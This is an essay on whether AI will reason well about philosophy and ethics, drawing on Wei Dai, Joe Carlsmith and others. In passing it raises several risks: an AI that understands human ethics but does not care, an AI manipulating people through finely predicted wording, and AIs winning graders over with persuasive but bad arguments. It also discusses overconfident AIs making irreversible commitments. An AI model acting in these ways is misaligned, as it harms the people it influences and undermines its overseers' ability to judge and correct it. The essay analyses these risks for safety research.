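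Developers could try to train an AI to imitate philosophers. In Dai's simple model, philosophers propose arguments and evaluate them, and the experience changes how they do both. But there is little data on how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe most of what changes in a philosopher's mind. Training a model only to evaluate arguments might be feasible, and developers could then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this shortcut might work, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it would be safe.

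A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they agreed with one another and with people who had been left to think undisturbed. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought of yet and so wouldn't know to test for. Dai thought it less risky to give a group of the best researchers and philosophers a safe place to work without a deadline.

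Few people work on the problem. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai summarises the private views of four acquaintances. One expects an early aligned AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and would leave philosophy to the copies. Another has an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and is too busy to discuss it. The other two give the problem some thought but spend their time on other work.

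A reader of that post doubted that thinking about philosophy in isolation would help. The reader argued that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without contact with reality, and that building a company or an institution would teach them more. Dai asked which philosophical questions anybody had cleared up that way. The reader also suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Another commenter said this would make the work more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating to something smarter than themselves.

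### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, asked Dai in a 2026 interview whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated in the same way.

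*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. But METR reported in the same month that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Neither finding is directly about philosophy, where answers may be even harder to check. An experienced reader can often tell a good research report from a bad one even if no program can, but experts on Newcomb's problem still disagree about the answer.

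Skills might also carry over from one field to another. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asks whether training on games and code could make models better at learning in fields where data are scarce. Arvind Narayanan, who is more sceptical about the pace of change, agrees that this is what people should watch for.

There is little evidence about how well AI models do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad was surprised in 2025 when successive leading models began to answer his questions about wisdom well. These are two people's impressions, and a model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy could give wise-sounding answers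 that it wouldn't act on. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that current benchmarks largely leave out metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). An AI would need both abilities to find a fault in its own philosophy.

Dai also expects a lag because people understand philosophy less well than they understand science or mathematics. Set theory gives a formal account of mathematics, and a weighted mixture of programs, like the one AIXI uses, gives a rough account of science, but philosophy has nothing comparable. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, it is more likely that the same methods could automate all of them. But whether philosophy is called a science matters less than whether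 anything corrects its mistakes, and mistakes in ethics often go uncorrected.

Dai has also suggested that philosophy might keep up because AI could speed it up more than it speeds up science, since scientists have to wait for experimental results and philosophers mostly don't. That would help only if the AI reasoned well, because otherwise it would reach wrong conclusions sooner.

### Knowing how to do philosophy and being disposed to do it

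Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, shares some of Dai's concerns but is more hopeful. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats philosophy largely as a way of extending concepts such as honesty to new cases. He argues that AIs will need both the ability and the disposition to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, because they will meet many cases that people never have.

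Carlsmith expects AI to eventually become good at philosophical reasoning by default, because a superintelligent AI would be better than people at everything. Such an AI would know how people would extend their ethics to a dilemma about manipulation, for example, but it might not care.

Making an AI disposed to reason well about philosophy is harder than making it capable of doing so, though *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats this mostly as one more case of getting good conceptual research out of a capable AI. Philosophy could be special for two reasons. Different alien species might converge on similar ways to judge whether a new technology is safe, but perhaps not on similar ethics, so training in other fields may not produce the right philosophical habits by accident. People also can't check a moral theory against later events, as they can a forecast.

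The argument about capability works for an AI that surpasses people at everything. In a reply to the essay, Dai asks about an AI that surpasses them in most areas but lags behind, or has become distorted, in philosophy. Dai thinks it would be too late by then to stop the transition to AI. Carlsmith accepts that timing matters, because people may want philosophical help from AIs well before any of them is superintelligent. So they disagree mainly about how uneven AI's abilities will be in the years when those abilities matter most.

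They also differ over the standard an AI should meet. Carlsmith chose "human-like" over "correct" because ethics, and perhaps other parts of philosophy, may have no objectively right answers. Dai replies that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much people disagree. An AI that reasoned as people do on reflection would inherit any mistake that survives human reflection, and people couldn't find that mistake by checking whether they approved of the AI's conclusions.

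If philosophical questions have no objective answers, an AI can't inherit mistaken ones, but someone still has to choose whose philosophy it should follow. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whose values an AI should serve, and takes no position on it. Dai dislikes every option so far, which are for developers to impose their own tradition on everybody else, have AIs reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or look for a compromise.

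### Errors that people could survive, and errors that would last

Carlsmith is fairly calm about this, mainly because people already get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. These questions range from the trivial, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, to the serious, such as whether a fetus is a person. The stakes often fall as a case becomes less clear. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation counts as alive. It also takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Mistakes can be harmful without being catastrophic, as long as they don't set people permanently on the wrong course.

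Carlsmith's clearest example of a philosophical mistake that might matter is misjudging what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing is plainly wrong, but people have no settled view on when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. An AI that can predict how a person will respond to each possible wording will have far more control over people than any parent or advertiser. It may not be able to ask for guidance, because the case may be too complicated to explain or there may be too little time. Even if it can ask a clear question, one wording may lead the person to say yes and another to say no, so the AI would have to decide what counts as manipulation before asking.

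This problem will also arrive early, because researchers will be talking to the AIs from the start, and the AIs will already need a good enough concept of manipulation. Carlsmith suggests first building AIs that don't go rogue, then using them to help with the philosophy that requires a close match to human thinking. That could work for questions that can wait, such as the rules for settling space, but not for manipulation.

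Some irreversible decisions would rest on even less familiar concepts. One writer imagines two copies of an AI that follows its developers' wishes and excels at everything anybody can score. They are considering acausal trade, which is cooperation with distant agents they can never contact but assume reason similarly. One copy estimates a 0.213 probability that certain distant AIs decide as it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that estimate. The first answers that they work, because they have produced accurate forecasts in many settings. But nobody can score this forecast, and the principles help to define what "working" means. Asking more copies raises the same problem. The two then think of consulting an idealised version of their developers' views, but realise that they don't know what "idealised" means.

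The trade isn't urgent, so the copies could leave it alone. If they made a binding commitment anyway, it would depend on principles that neither could defend. A rule meant to keep the AI open-minded could cause the same problem. Suppose an AI commits to whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted, and defines that version as one that still sets priors the way the AI does now. If it later decides that priors are the wrong way to handle uncertainty, the commitment will still require it to use them.

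In a discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai sees a significant chance that people will get lucky and a good future won't require very hard philosophy, but doesn't want to rely on luck. For instance, people may be unable to influence other universes, in which case they would lose nothing by never working out how to try.

### Plans for making AI better at philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Philosophy needs few experiments, so progress could be quick, and advanced AIs could do an enormous amount of work on devising better methods. Human history is also encouraging, because people evolved a general ability to reason without being selected for their views on Newcomb's problem. That ability lets them know things they can't verify, such as that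 no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished.

The leprechaun is an easy case. Bentham's Bulldog also gives a harder one, Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle that still divides philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example. If readers choose conflicting examples, some of them must be wrong about what they know. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that careful reflection may only make beliefs more consistent, so an AI with the wrong starting points could stay wrong.

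Still, an AI could be useful without being right about everything. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AIs will probably get closer to the truth than people do, and that even a slightly improved version of today's models would make sensible decisions. Without AIs, those decisions may fall to a few hurried politicians rather than a patient community of philosophers.

One plan is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train better AIs, which then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on each generation being able to recognise philosophy better than its own. People can often do that, but some answers are as hard to check as they are to find. To confirm that a chess move is the best one available, a player may have to consider every reply, every reply to that, and so on, which is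 also how a player finds the best move. Philosophical debate may be similar.

The ladder could also select for the wrong thing. Dai doubts that human judgement is safe against an AI that is much better than people at finding whatever earns a high grade, which might be an argument that persuades for bad reasons. On a Forethought podcast, the interviewer doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough, and the speakers then discuss the risk that graders who reject weird conclusions could lock in something mediocre. For example, a philosopher in 1700 might well have rejected much of what people now believe about ethics.

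Carl Shulman proposed another plan, in which developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, such as trusting intuitions about particular cases or trusting simple principles. They would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and math problems, and ask the most successful ones about philosophy. This should expose any rule that works badly in every field. But as with "green" and "grue", two sets of rules could score equally on every checkable question and still disagree about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that morality might depend on having the right intuitions to begin with, and suggests trusting the AIs where their approaches converge. Agreement would be good evidence to the extent that the AIs don't share their errors.

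### Would such an AI recommend waiting?

After replying to Carlsmith, Dai noticed a way that people might still stop in time. The AIs could realise that they are bad at philosophy, understand what that implies for strategy, and recommend a pause. Dai calls this a narrow path and thinks AIs will probably lack such strategic competence by default, though it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.

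A simple calculation shows why the AI's view of itself matters so much. Suppose it can take a permanent step now, or wait until somebody has settled the philosophical question on which the step depends. The right step is worth 1 and the wrong step is worth 0. If the AI thinks it is right with probability *p*, it values acting now at *p*. If waiting costs a share *c* of the value but guarantees the right step, it values waiting at 1 − *c*. It should therefore wait only if

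c < 1 − p

An AI that is 99% sure of its view will wait only if waiting would lose less than 1% of the value. If AIs like it are right about such questions 60% of the time, waiting is worth a loss of up to 40%. The AI can do this calculation correctly and still act far too soon, because it overestimates how likely it is to be right.

People could decide to wait without an AI's advice, but Dai is thinking of a time when AIs outperform people at most things and can build their own successors. By then, people may have come to rely on them for advice about strategy as well. An AI that expressed doubt about everything would give people no more reason to delay an irreversible decision than a routine one. It would have to know that its confidence deserved less trust in ethics than in chemistry.

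### Keeping philosophical mistakes correctable

The safeguard that requires the least philosophy is to keep decisions reversible. For example, an agreement about settling space could expire after 20 years unless people renewed it, and AIs could avoid binding commitments to distant agents. But delay has drawbacks and may itself close off options. Reversing a decision also requires somebody who still wants to reverse it. If AIs with a faulty concept of manipulation gradually changed what people wanted, nobody might ask to reverse a decision even though it remained formally open.

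Developers can also train AIs on philosophical practice. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* favours examples of people extending a principle to a new case as they meet it over the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. It also proposes practice in related skills, such as the calibration of good forecasters. The best human judges would grade the AI's work, followed by judges with AI help. Dai thinks this feedback would be slow and expensive, and that an AI might look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy.

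Carlsmith would also let AIs reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting where researchers could observe the result. One useful experiment would be to give copies of a model the same arguments in different orders. If the copies reached contradictory views, that would reveal an error, but as with the consistency tests for pairs of models, agreement wouldn't rule one out.

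Finally, people can ask an AI where its methods are weakest. For a conclusion about space settlement, it could list the assumptions that matter most, identify those that no observation could test, and give the best case against each. Some people hope that AIs will do philosophy mainly this way, by mapping out possible positions and the objections to them without acting on views of their own. An AI with a bad standard of argument might leave its worst assumption off the list or dismiss the best objection to it. But people could still take the list to somebody who reasons differently before doing anything permanent.
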